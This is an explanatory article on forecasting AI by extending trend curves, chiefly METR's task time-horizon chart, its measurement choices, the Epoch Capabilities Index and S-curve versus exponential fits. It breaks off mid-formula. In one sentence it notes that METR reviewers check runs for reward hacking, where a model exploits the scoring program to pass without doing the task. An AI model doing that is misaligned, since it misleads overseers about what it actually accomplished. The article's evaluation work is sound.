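# Criticisms of extending exponential curves to predict AI: trend charts, Hubert Dreyfus's objections, and the comparison with the ultraviolet catastrophe

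## What does it mean to forecast AI by extending a curve?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. People ask most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. One popular way to make such a forecast is extrapolation, which means fitting a pattern to observed data and using it to predict values outside the observed range. The forecaster draws a line through the points on a chart of past progress, extends it to a height that seems to stand for AGI, and takes the date at that point as the forecast.

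People were extending curves to predict technology before the current AI boom. Gordon Moore, the cofounder of Intel, noticed that the density of components on computer chips was doubling at a regular pace and predicted that this would continue. The prediction held up for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, which places a newer chart by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in the same tradition. The chart shows the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model should complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Researchers and investors watch it closely, and a lot of money depends on trends like this one continuing. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* describes the whole AI boom as a series of bets on exponential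 growth.

### The parts of a forecast

A curve-based forecast has four parts:

- a quantity that someone has measured over time;
- a curve that the forecaster fits to the measurements;
- a threshold, meaning a value of the quantity that the forecaster takes to mean "AGI" or "automates this job";
- the date at which the curve meets the threshold.

People mostly quote the date, but it contains no information of its own. It follows from the other parts.

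The study behind METR's chart is a good example because each part of its forecast is explicit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured the 50% time horizon of leading models released between 2019 and 2025. They fitted an exponential curve and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. They chose a threshold of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The extended curve reached that threshold in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

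Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because of the AI researcher Richard Ngo's idea of a "one-month AGI", an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who get a month to do the same task. Ngo held that such a system would beat people at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. The other reason was that a new employee finishes settling in and starts to be worth the salary after about a month. Kwa and colleagues added that a one-month horizon on software tasks is not the same as one-month AGI, though they thought a system with such a horizon might be quite generally capable.

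More testing on software tasks could improve the measurements and the curve without settling what 167 hours means. The two-year interval doesn't cover that question either. It reflects noise in the data and some choices of method, but not future changes in the trend or the gap between test tasks and real work, which Kwa and colleagues said accounted for most of their uncertainty.

It is also hard to set a threshold for AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* uses the term to mean AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as the level at which automated systems outperform people on most tasks. A system could outperform people on most individual tasks and still be unable to do a job that combines many of them. Obsolete's *In Defense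 of “Artificial Intelligence”* drops the term as too abused to be useful and considers instead a machine that produces labor. Two forecasters can agree on every data point and still make predictions years apart because they use different thresholds for AGI.

### Three kinds of growth

Most arguments about the curve come down to a choice between three shapes.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. If y₀ is the starting value and d the doubling time, the value after time t is

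y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/d)

On an ordinary axis, where equal steps represent equal amounts, this curve stays almost flat for a long time and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic axis, equal steps represent equal multiples, so one, two, four and eight hours are evenly spaced. The same growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. METR's best-known chart uses a logarithmic axis, so a straight line on it indicates exponential progress, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The straight line also makes extrapolation look easy, because anyone can extend it with a ruler.

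An S-curve, also known as a logistic or sigmoid curve, starts out looking exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. With K for the ceiling, r for the early growth rate and m for the midpoint, the formula is

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

The midpoint is the inflection point, where the quantity is at half its ceiling and its growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. On an ordinary axis the curve looks like a stretched S. On a logarithmic axis it starts as a nearly straight line, then bends and flattens out. The bend is gentle at first, and a quantity at a tenth of its ceiling is still growing at 90% of its original rate.

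Hyperbolic growth goes the other way, and its doubling time keeps shrinking. The simplest formula is

y(t) = C / (T − t)

where C is a constant and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Each doubling takes half of the time that remains. With eight years to go until T, the next doubling takes four years, the one after that two, then one, and infinitely many doublings fit in before the eight years are up. On an ordinary axis the curve climbs towards a vertical wall at T. It does so on a logarithmic axis too, bending upward all the way, whereas an exponential stays straight and has a finite value on every date, however distant.

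Feedback can produce hyperbolic growth, and AI that helps to build better AI would be a form of feedback. Kwa and colleagues found that a hyperbolic curve fitted their data up to early 2025 poorly, while an exponential fitted very well. But they also give a reason to expect faster than exponential growth in the long run. Suppose an AGI could do every task that human experts can do, at a given success rate, no matter how long the task takes a person. Its time horizon at that rate would then be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so it can't give a date for AGI defined this way. The forecaster has to switch to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, or accept a finite stand-in such as the work-month.

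### From 16 hours to a work-month

Take 16 hours as the starting point. That is about where METR's chart stood in May 2026, after the addition of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. The threshold is 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as much. The number of doublings needed is

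log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

Going from 16 hours to 128 takes three doublings, and reaching the target takes a fraction of another. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the wait. This is 24 months at seven months per doubling, the long-run pace since 2019, and 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

Some data support the faster pace. METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days, or 3.6 months, on its original set of tasks and 89 days on an enlarged set. The 89-day figure would cut the wait to about 10 months. A doubling time of 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, the rate in the title of the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*. The post says the current rate suggests a median AGI timeline of three years, though the post also predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027.

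An error in the starting value affects the forecast less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon was 8 hours instead of 16, the predicted date is one doubling time later, which is 3.6 months on the fast assumption. If the doubling time is twice as long as assumed, the wait doubles.

The shape of the curve can matter even more. The curves in the table below differ only in shape. Each starts at 16 hours and initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months.

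| Curve | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 12 months |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 200 hours | 19 months |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 150 hours | never |
| Hyperbolic | under 5 months |

The hyperbolic curve in the table reaches infinity 5.2 months after May 2026, in October 2026, but the horizon did not become infinite then. This rules out that hyperbola but not those with a later T, which would have been growing more slowly in May.

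The 12-month figure is only the result of arithmetic on the inputs. To turn it into a forecast, someone has to argue that 16 hours was a sound measurement, that the doubling time will hold for another 3.4 doublings, and that something important happens at 167 hours.

### Where the criticisms strike

Some critics say the quantity is badly measured. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and the sample of human testers is small and biased, and concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, not a direct physical measurement like the quantity in Moore's law, so better statistics can improve it.

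Measurement error could move the forecast date by months. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 hours to 66. At 3.6 months per doubling, a start at 5 hours puts the work-month 18 months away, and a start at 66 hours puts it 5 months away, a difference of 13 months. The doubling time seems more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human completion times in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For lack of data, it did not test one possible bias, that the harder tasks had stronger human testers. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer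 and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Other critics accept the measurements but expect the curve to flatten. Axios argues that every real exponential flattens eventually, and that Moore's law itself ran into the physics of heat at the atomic scale. Few forecasters would deny this, but they dispute whether the curve will flatten before or after it reaches the threshold. As the table shows, ceilings of 150 and 200 hours have very different consequences.

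Critics also object to curves that never flatten, comparing them to the ultraviolet catastrophe. This is the prediction of classical physics that a hot body radiates infinite energy at high frequencies, which no real body does. The critics say a growth curve that rises to infinity similarly shows that someone has applied a formula outside the conditions under which it has been shown to hold.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that the 50% threshold is a low bar and that success on software tasks is not general intelligence. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so if that ratio still holds, requiring 80% success would delay the forecast by two to two and a half doublings, or seven to nine months at the fast pace. Marcus's second complaint is harder to convert into months. METR itself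 says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, partly because most jobs are not made of well-specified tasks that a computer can score. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that the length of real work AI can handle is much shorter than the charts suggest, and that the gap is growing. A forecaster could allow for a constant gap by using a higher threshold, but a growing gap means that the test horizon and the real one have different doubling times, which delays the forecast date much more.

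The last group of critics doubts that any height on the chart corresponds to AGI, so raising the threshold does not answer their objection. The best known is Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017), an American philosopher who argued from the 1960s onward that the symbolic AI of the day, which applied explicit rules to explicit symbols, could not reach human-like intelligence. He argued that human intelligence rests on bodily skill and a sense of what matters in a situation, which such rules cannot capture.

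## What do the charts of AI capability measure?

METR calculates a model's time horizon indirectly, from a set of tasks, the times that human testers needed for them, and a statistical curve. The details of this method can change the result a lot. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, one model's horizon rose by 55% and another's fell by 57%, though the models had not changed.

### How a model gets its place on the chart

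From January 2026 until an update in November, METR's set had 228 tasks, which would take a person from a second to more than 20 hours. Of these, 157 came from HCAST, a collection of mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems. Another 66 were very short tasks, and 5 came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems where the goal is to optimize something. Every task was self-contained, and a program could check the result.

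To measure task length, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If two testers succeed in one hour and four hours, the length is two hours, the square root of one times four. If nobody tried the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length.

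METR then connects the model to software that lets it use tools and work in steps, and runs it on each task six to eight times. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring program to pass without doing the task, and rescore the runs where they find it.

This produces a scatter of results, with mostly passes on short tasks and mostly failures on long ones. METR fits a logistic curve to it, the same S shape as in growth curves but running downward, with task length on the horizontal axis instead of time. A March 2026 note by METR on its modeling choices gives the formula for the probability p that a model succeeds at a task of length t:

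p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The fit chooses h and β separately for each model, so as to make the observed passes and failures as probable as possible. Tasks that closely resemble each other get less weight. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

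t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% the term in brackets is 1/4, and the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is a convenient example. METR first put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, figures that the LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed at the time. Putting both into the formula gives a β of about 0.8, and from there the curve yields a predicted success rate for any task:

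| Task length for a person | Predicted success rate of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 had an even chance of passing every two-hour task.

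METR calculates its error bars by drawing random samples from the tasks and attempts and repeating the fit on each sample. For GPT-5, the 95% interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes, about a factor of two on either side of the estimate.

The last step is to use regression to fit a straight line to the logarithm of h against the models' release dates. The slope of the line gives the number of doublings per month, and its inverse is the doubling time. Two points are enough for a rough estimate. METR's original figure for GPT-4, released in March 2023, was 5.4 minutes, and its figure for GPT-5, released 29 months later, was about 138 minutes. That is a 26-fold increase, or 4.7 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 6.2 months.

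### What METR has changed since 2025

The chart first appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a preprint that Kwa and colleagues later retitled. The preprint used 170 tasks, and the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Over the next nine months, horizons grew about sixfold, and the supply of hard tasks began to run out.

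METR responded in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks of eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. METR then tested 14 models again or recalculated their horizons, some of which changed a good deal:

| Model | Horizon on the original tasks | Horizon on the 1.1 tasks |
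|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The older model's estimate fell and the newer models' estimates rose, so the line got steeper. The rough calculation from GPT-4 to GPT-5 now gives 4.9 months per doubling instead of 6.2. METR's own regression on models since 2023 now gives a doubling time of 131 days, down from 165. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is not a fully independent check, because METR reused the old figures for models from before 2023. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend. A forecast that extends the post-2023 line therefore depends partly on METR's choice of tasks.

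In March 2026 METR corrected its fitting procedure by removing a penalty that pushed β towards zero. The penalty had made every curve too shallow and inflated the horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell back to about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file as it stood in October.

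In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached the 16-hour mark above which METR considers these measurements unreliable. They are unreliable partly because METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model succeeds half the time, and the set then in use contained nothing longer than 30 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that long tasks are also scarcer than short ones, and that the time a human would take on them is more often guessed. In Time Horizon 1.1, human testers had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

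The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues raised this ceiling with longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially on the new tasks, though models do worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. It gives the doubling time of the earlier chart as four months. So the trend continued past the limit of the old tasks, which had been uncertain in May.

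### The tasks and the people who timed them

Witkin bases much of the case against the chart on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. A program scores the tasks, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgments. They don't involve coordinating or competing with other agents. Few require economical use of a limited resource or have severe consequences for a mistake.

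One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR about the limitations of time horizons, raises another problem that may be more serious. AI companies train their models heavily by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, and METR needs the same kind of task. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which the author says is hard. METR may also be selecting the kind of work in which fast progress is likely, because it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two.

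METR's main reply is that it found similar exponential growth when it applied the method to other fields. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, visual computer use would be three to four years behind software. At 3.6 months, it would be about two years behind or a little less. For forecasting office work in general, the choice of field matters more than any statistical correction METR has made.

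There is also evidence that the time a task takes a human doesn't always measure its difficulty for an AI. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known prices, and found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success rate. If price is a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, as it should be, then longer jobs were no harder for the models, and no time horizon could describe the results. The METR author reports this finding and admits not knowing why it occurred.

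Witkin also complains that the human testers were few and unrepresentative, drawn from METR's own peers. The testers were not a random sample of programmers, since most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They also lacked the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs, so METR thinks they probably took longer than an expert at work would. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

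Errors of this kind affect the trend much less than the horizons. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is too, and on a logarithmic axis the whole line moves up by one doubling without getting steeper. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers changed the horizons a lot but hardly changed the doubling time.

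ErnestScribbler also counted testers' failed attempts, which METR leaves out. If a tester gives up after six hours, the task would take that person more than six hours, so ignoring the attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. Including the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR excludes them because testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

An error that grows with task length is more worrying, because it changes the slope of the trend line. Suppose METR's ten-hour tasks really take five hours, while its one-minute tasks do take a minute. The chart then shows 9.2 doublings between them when there were really 8.2, so the true doubling time is about 12% longer than the measured one, which is tolerable. But if a forecaster uses only the recent part of the chart, where horizons rose from one hour to ten, the same error turns 3.3 doublings into 2.3, and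 the true doubling time is 43% longer. The METR author says that the large range of task lengths protects the long-run trend, but that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025, because most of the long tasks have no measured human times.

Witkin concludes that almost nothing of substance can be learned from the chart, which seems too strong. The criticisms are good reasons to doubt a claim that a model has a 12-hour horizon, and better reasons not to apply that figure to jobs outside software. But they don't explain away a rise in the horizon from minutes to many hours in three years on tasks of the same general kind.

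### How much depends on the curve

In a March 2026 note, METR tested how much its horizon estimates would change under different but equally reasonable statistical choices. The note focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of just under 12 hours was then the longest on the chart.

Failing easy tasks can lengthen a model's estimated 50% time horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Because a steep curve gives these failures a very low probability, the fitting process flattens the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated the effect by editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the edit only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

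METR then tried other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and others that let the data determine the shape. For recent models, these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the results on it. A logistic curve with the same β for every model predicted them best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

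When METR dropped the publicly available tasks, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate, although the drop could suggest that the model had seen the answers in training. Almost the whole difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks, so a few problems on which one model happens to be strong can add several hours to its horizon.

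The other check concerned noise in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by testers fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest therefore include a disproportionate number of overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes on all tasks, or 5 hours 20 minutes on only the private ones. METR warns against taking these numbers too seriously, because the method for removing the noise is itself an extrapolation.

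Even the lowest of these figures is just inside the published interval of about 5 to 66 hours. The difference between 12 hours and 5 hours 20 minutes is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the fast pace. That difference matters for ranking two models, but not much for forecasting a date several years away.

Nguyen and Fithian question a more basic assumption, that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover equal distances on METR's axis.

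Lee lists GPT-4, from 2023, at 4 minutes and OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, at 40 minutes. Leading models crossed the flat stretch between the two, so some of the growth in those two years was easier to achieve. The doublings since then have therefore been harder, and their fast pace is, if anything, more impressive than it looks on the chart.

### Half the time is a low bar

Gary Marcus's objection to the 50% threshold is easy to sympathize with. Few employers would keep an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model for working out how much shorter the horizon becomes at higher success rates. Suppose a task is a chain of small steps, any of which can ruin it, and the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human time. The success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon h as its half-life:

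p = 2^(−t/h)

Solving for t gives t = h × log₂(1/p). For 80% success, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 95% horizon is about a fourteenth and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

In this model the ratios never change, so raising the standard delays a forecast by a fixed amount. Requiring 95% success delays it by 3.8 doublings, which is 13 or 14 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months and 26 months if each takes seven. Marcus's objection would then be right about the present level but would make little difference to a forecast decades ahead.

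METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than a third, however:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon in Ord's model | 80% horizon from METR's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3 hours 50 minutes | about 70 minutes |

The first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues put the typical ratio at about five, and for the two Claude models it is more than ten. Part of the discrepancy is an artifact of failures on easy tasks and noise in the human times, which both push METR's 80% figures down. But correcting for these doesn't bring the ratio down to three. METR also tried a Weibull curve, which generalizes Ord's model by letting the risk of failure rise or fall as a task goes on. With the correction for noise, this curve gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon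 of 6 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 14 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. A ratio that high requires the risk of failure per minute to be lower on long tasks than on short ones.

GPT-5's results suggest why. If it always passes a third of the tasks of a given length and always fails another third, its success depends heavily on which task it gets, not only on the chance of a random error building up over the task. A mixture of easy tasks and tasks it can't do produces a shallower curve than Ord's, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones. Ord's model may still describe the risk within one kind of task, but it is too optimistic as a conversion rule for METR's chart.

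The 80% horizon also appeared to stall for a while. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 minutes to 27. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* took this to mean that the new model did well mainly on longer tasks. If that had continued, the chart would have shown rapid progress at unreliable work and hardly any at reliable work. It's hard to know how much the stall means, because METR fits only two numbers per model, so doing better on very hard tasks can flatten the fitted curve and lower the 80% horizon even if the model hasn't become worse at anything. The 80% horizon for Opus 4.6, three months later, was more than twice as high.

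Nobody has measured horizons well at the success rates that matter most to Marcus's objection. The METR author accepts that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or better, but calculates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very diverse tasks for each range of lengths, nearly all of them free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

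### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI avoids human times altogether. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, using item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. In the standard form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

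s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is nearly METR's formula. METR fixes the difficulty of each task in advance, as the logarithm of the human time, and gives each model its own slope. The ECI estimates difficulties and capabilities in the same fit, so a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks. Each estimate depends on the other, but the fit can still compare benchmarks because the sets of models tested on them overlap. If one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, their results on B put all three tests on the same scale.

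The method solves a problem with ordinary benchmark charts, which flatten as scores approach 100%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 scores 50%. The next 14 points of capability raise the score to 80%, the 14 after that to 94%, and the 14 after that to only 98.5%. Each equal gain in capability adds less to the score. If the index includes harder benchmarks, it can keep rising after scores on the easy ones have levelled off.

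The drawback is that the points have no natural meaning. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore has to fix the zero and the size of a point by convention. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 160 doesn't represent twice the capability of 80, and no score corresponds to a month of work in the way that 167 hours does.

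A difference in scores is easier to grasp as time. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), so one point is about 26 days of progress by the leading models. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, or 22 days per point. The estimates cover different periods and use different versions of the index, so the higher rate is weak evidence of acceleration.

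A steady gain of 14 points a year on the ECI is compatible with METR's exponential, even though it is a straight line on an ordinary axis, because capability in the ECI behaves like the logarithm of a time horizon. At METR's post-2024 pace of one doubling every 89 days, horizons double about four times a year, so each doubling corresponds to roughly three and a half ECI points.

Like METR's chart, the ECI depends on which tests exist, and AI companies can train for those tests. It also assumes that a single number can summarize a model's ability. METR found that horizons for visual computer use were at least 40 times shorter than those for software, so a single number can miss large differences between kinds of task. Two models with the same ECI could be good at quite different things, and a forecaster who extends the index is predicting an average over the tests Epoch AI includes.

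## Can the data tell endless exponential growth from growth that levels off?

Nobody expects time horizons to double forever. The practical question is whether the points on the chart can reveal a levelling-off before it happens, and for an S-curve they mostly can't. Long before its inflection point, the S-curve K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) is almost equal to the exponential K × e^(r(t − m)). Dividing one by the other shows how far apart they are:

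S-curve ÷ exponential = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − m)))

Three doublings before the inflection point, e^(r(t − m)) is 1/8 and the ratio of the S-curve to the exponential is 8/9, so the S-curve is 11% below the exponential. At the inflection point it is 50% below, or one doubling behind.

| Time, in doublings of the exponential | S-curve compared with the exponential | Share of the ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|
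| 3 before the inflection point | 11% lower | 11% |
| 2 before | 20% lower | 20% |
| 1 before | 33% lower | 33% |
| At the inflection point | 50% lower | 50% |
| 1 after | 67% lower | 67% |
| 3 after | 89% lower | 89% |

The last two columns always match, so a forecaster who knew the early exponential exactly could calculate the ceiling by dividing the latest value by its percentage shortfall from the exponential. If a 16-hour horizon is 5% below the exponential, the ceiling is 320 hours. If it is 10% below, the ceiling is 160 hours, and the curve never reaches the work-month of 167 hours. Telling these cases apart would take measurements accurate to a few percent, but the upper end of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview is about six and a half times the lower end.

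Using many models reduces the error, and some of it cancels because METR gives them mostly the same tasks. But the exponential's growth rate is also uncertain. METR estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161, which works out to between 2.3 and 3.4 doublings a year. After one year, that spread is already larger than the gap between an S-curve at its inflection point and the exponential it first followed, which is one doubling.

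METR gives two reasons for not using an S-curve. First, it has seen no sign of a slowdown. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a slowdown would barely show until the inflection point was close. Second, when only the left side of the curve is available, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason is a good one, and it is an equally good reason not to use the chart to rule out a ceiling.

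### A fitted inflection point in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 models, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was already in the past, on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had reported an inflection point far in the future when they fitted an S-curve to their own data.

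The S-curve also fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential, with a typical error (root mean square) of about 5 minutes against 18. However, Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimize the error in minutes, while METR chose its line to minimize the error in the logarithm of the horizon, so comparing the errors in minutes favors the S-curve.

A curve fitted to horizons in minutes depends almost entirely on the last few models, because small percentage errors on long horizons produce large squared errors. If the curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of zero instead of 5.4 minutes, the squared error is 29. If it misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by just 10%, the squared error is about 300. The last few models, from 2025, had horizons of 56, 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes, which is close to a straight line on an ordinary axis, and the middle of an S-curve looks like that too. A fit in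 logarithms penalizes missing GPT-4 by a factor of two as much as missing the newest model by a factor of two, and a prediction of zero would be infinitely wrong. This favors a curve that is roughly right in proportion from 2019 onward, even if it misses the newest models by half an hour.

Logarithms suit these data better because the measurement error is proportional to the value measured. METR's interval for GPT-4 ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, about a factor of two either way, and its interval for GPT-5 was just as wide in proportion. Fitting a curve in minutes gives heavy weight to differences among recent models that could easily be noise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing curves fitted in such different ways isn't fair.

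Later models provide a better test. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which the fitted curve reached on 6 June 2025. The leading horizon on that date was between o3's 94 minutes and Grok 4's 109, so the fitted curve was a little above 100 minutes and its ceiling was about 205 minutes, or just under three and a half hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 was already above the paper's ceiling, at 4 hours 49 minutes, a figure METR published on 19 December 2025, almost seven weeks before the paper came out. That estimate was not decisive, because METR (2026) gave an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which extends below the ceiling. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, three and a half times the ceiling, and by May Claude Mythos Preview was at about 16 hours.

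METR measured the last two models on its revised tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at 5.3 hours, less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon. The interval for Opus 4.6 began at 5 hours, just below the adjusted ceiling, so that ceiling remained possible, though unlikely, until the Mythos Preview result. Newsroom America later reported, in its account of METR's longer November tasks, that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, which rules out a ceiling of a few hours.

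### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues had a second model, which is more interesting because it gives a reason for the shape. It splits ability into two parts. One is the base model, which learns from huge amounts of text, and the other is reasoning, meaning the training that teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI's o1 introduced this kind of training in 2024. The time horizon h of a model released on date d is

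h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

where b is base ability, r is reasoning ability (zero for models without it), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. If b and r are both S-curves, b has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and r on 6 June 2026. On this account, base models were running out of steam just as reasoning arrived, and the combination looked like one unbroken exponential.

They also tried exponentials for b and r, and flexible curves called splines. The S-curves did best, with a typical error of 14 minutes, against 23 for the splines and 54 for the exponentials. But with a tiny γ₂, the exponential version can match METR's exponential almost exactly, and that had an error of only 18 minutes. The 54-minute error must therefore come largely from fitting the curves to passes and failures on individual tasks instead of to the horizons, so the ranking is weak evidence about which shape is right.

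A theorem supports the general idea. Write σ(x) for the standard S-curve 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and multiply k of them together, with inflection points spaced α apart:

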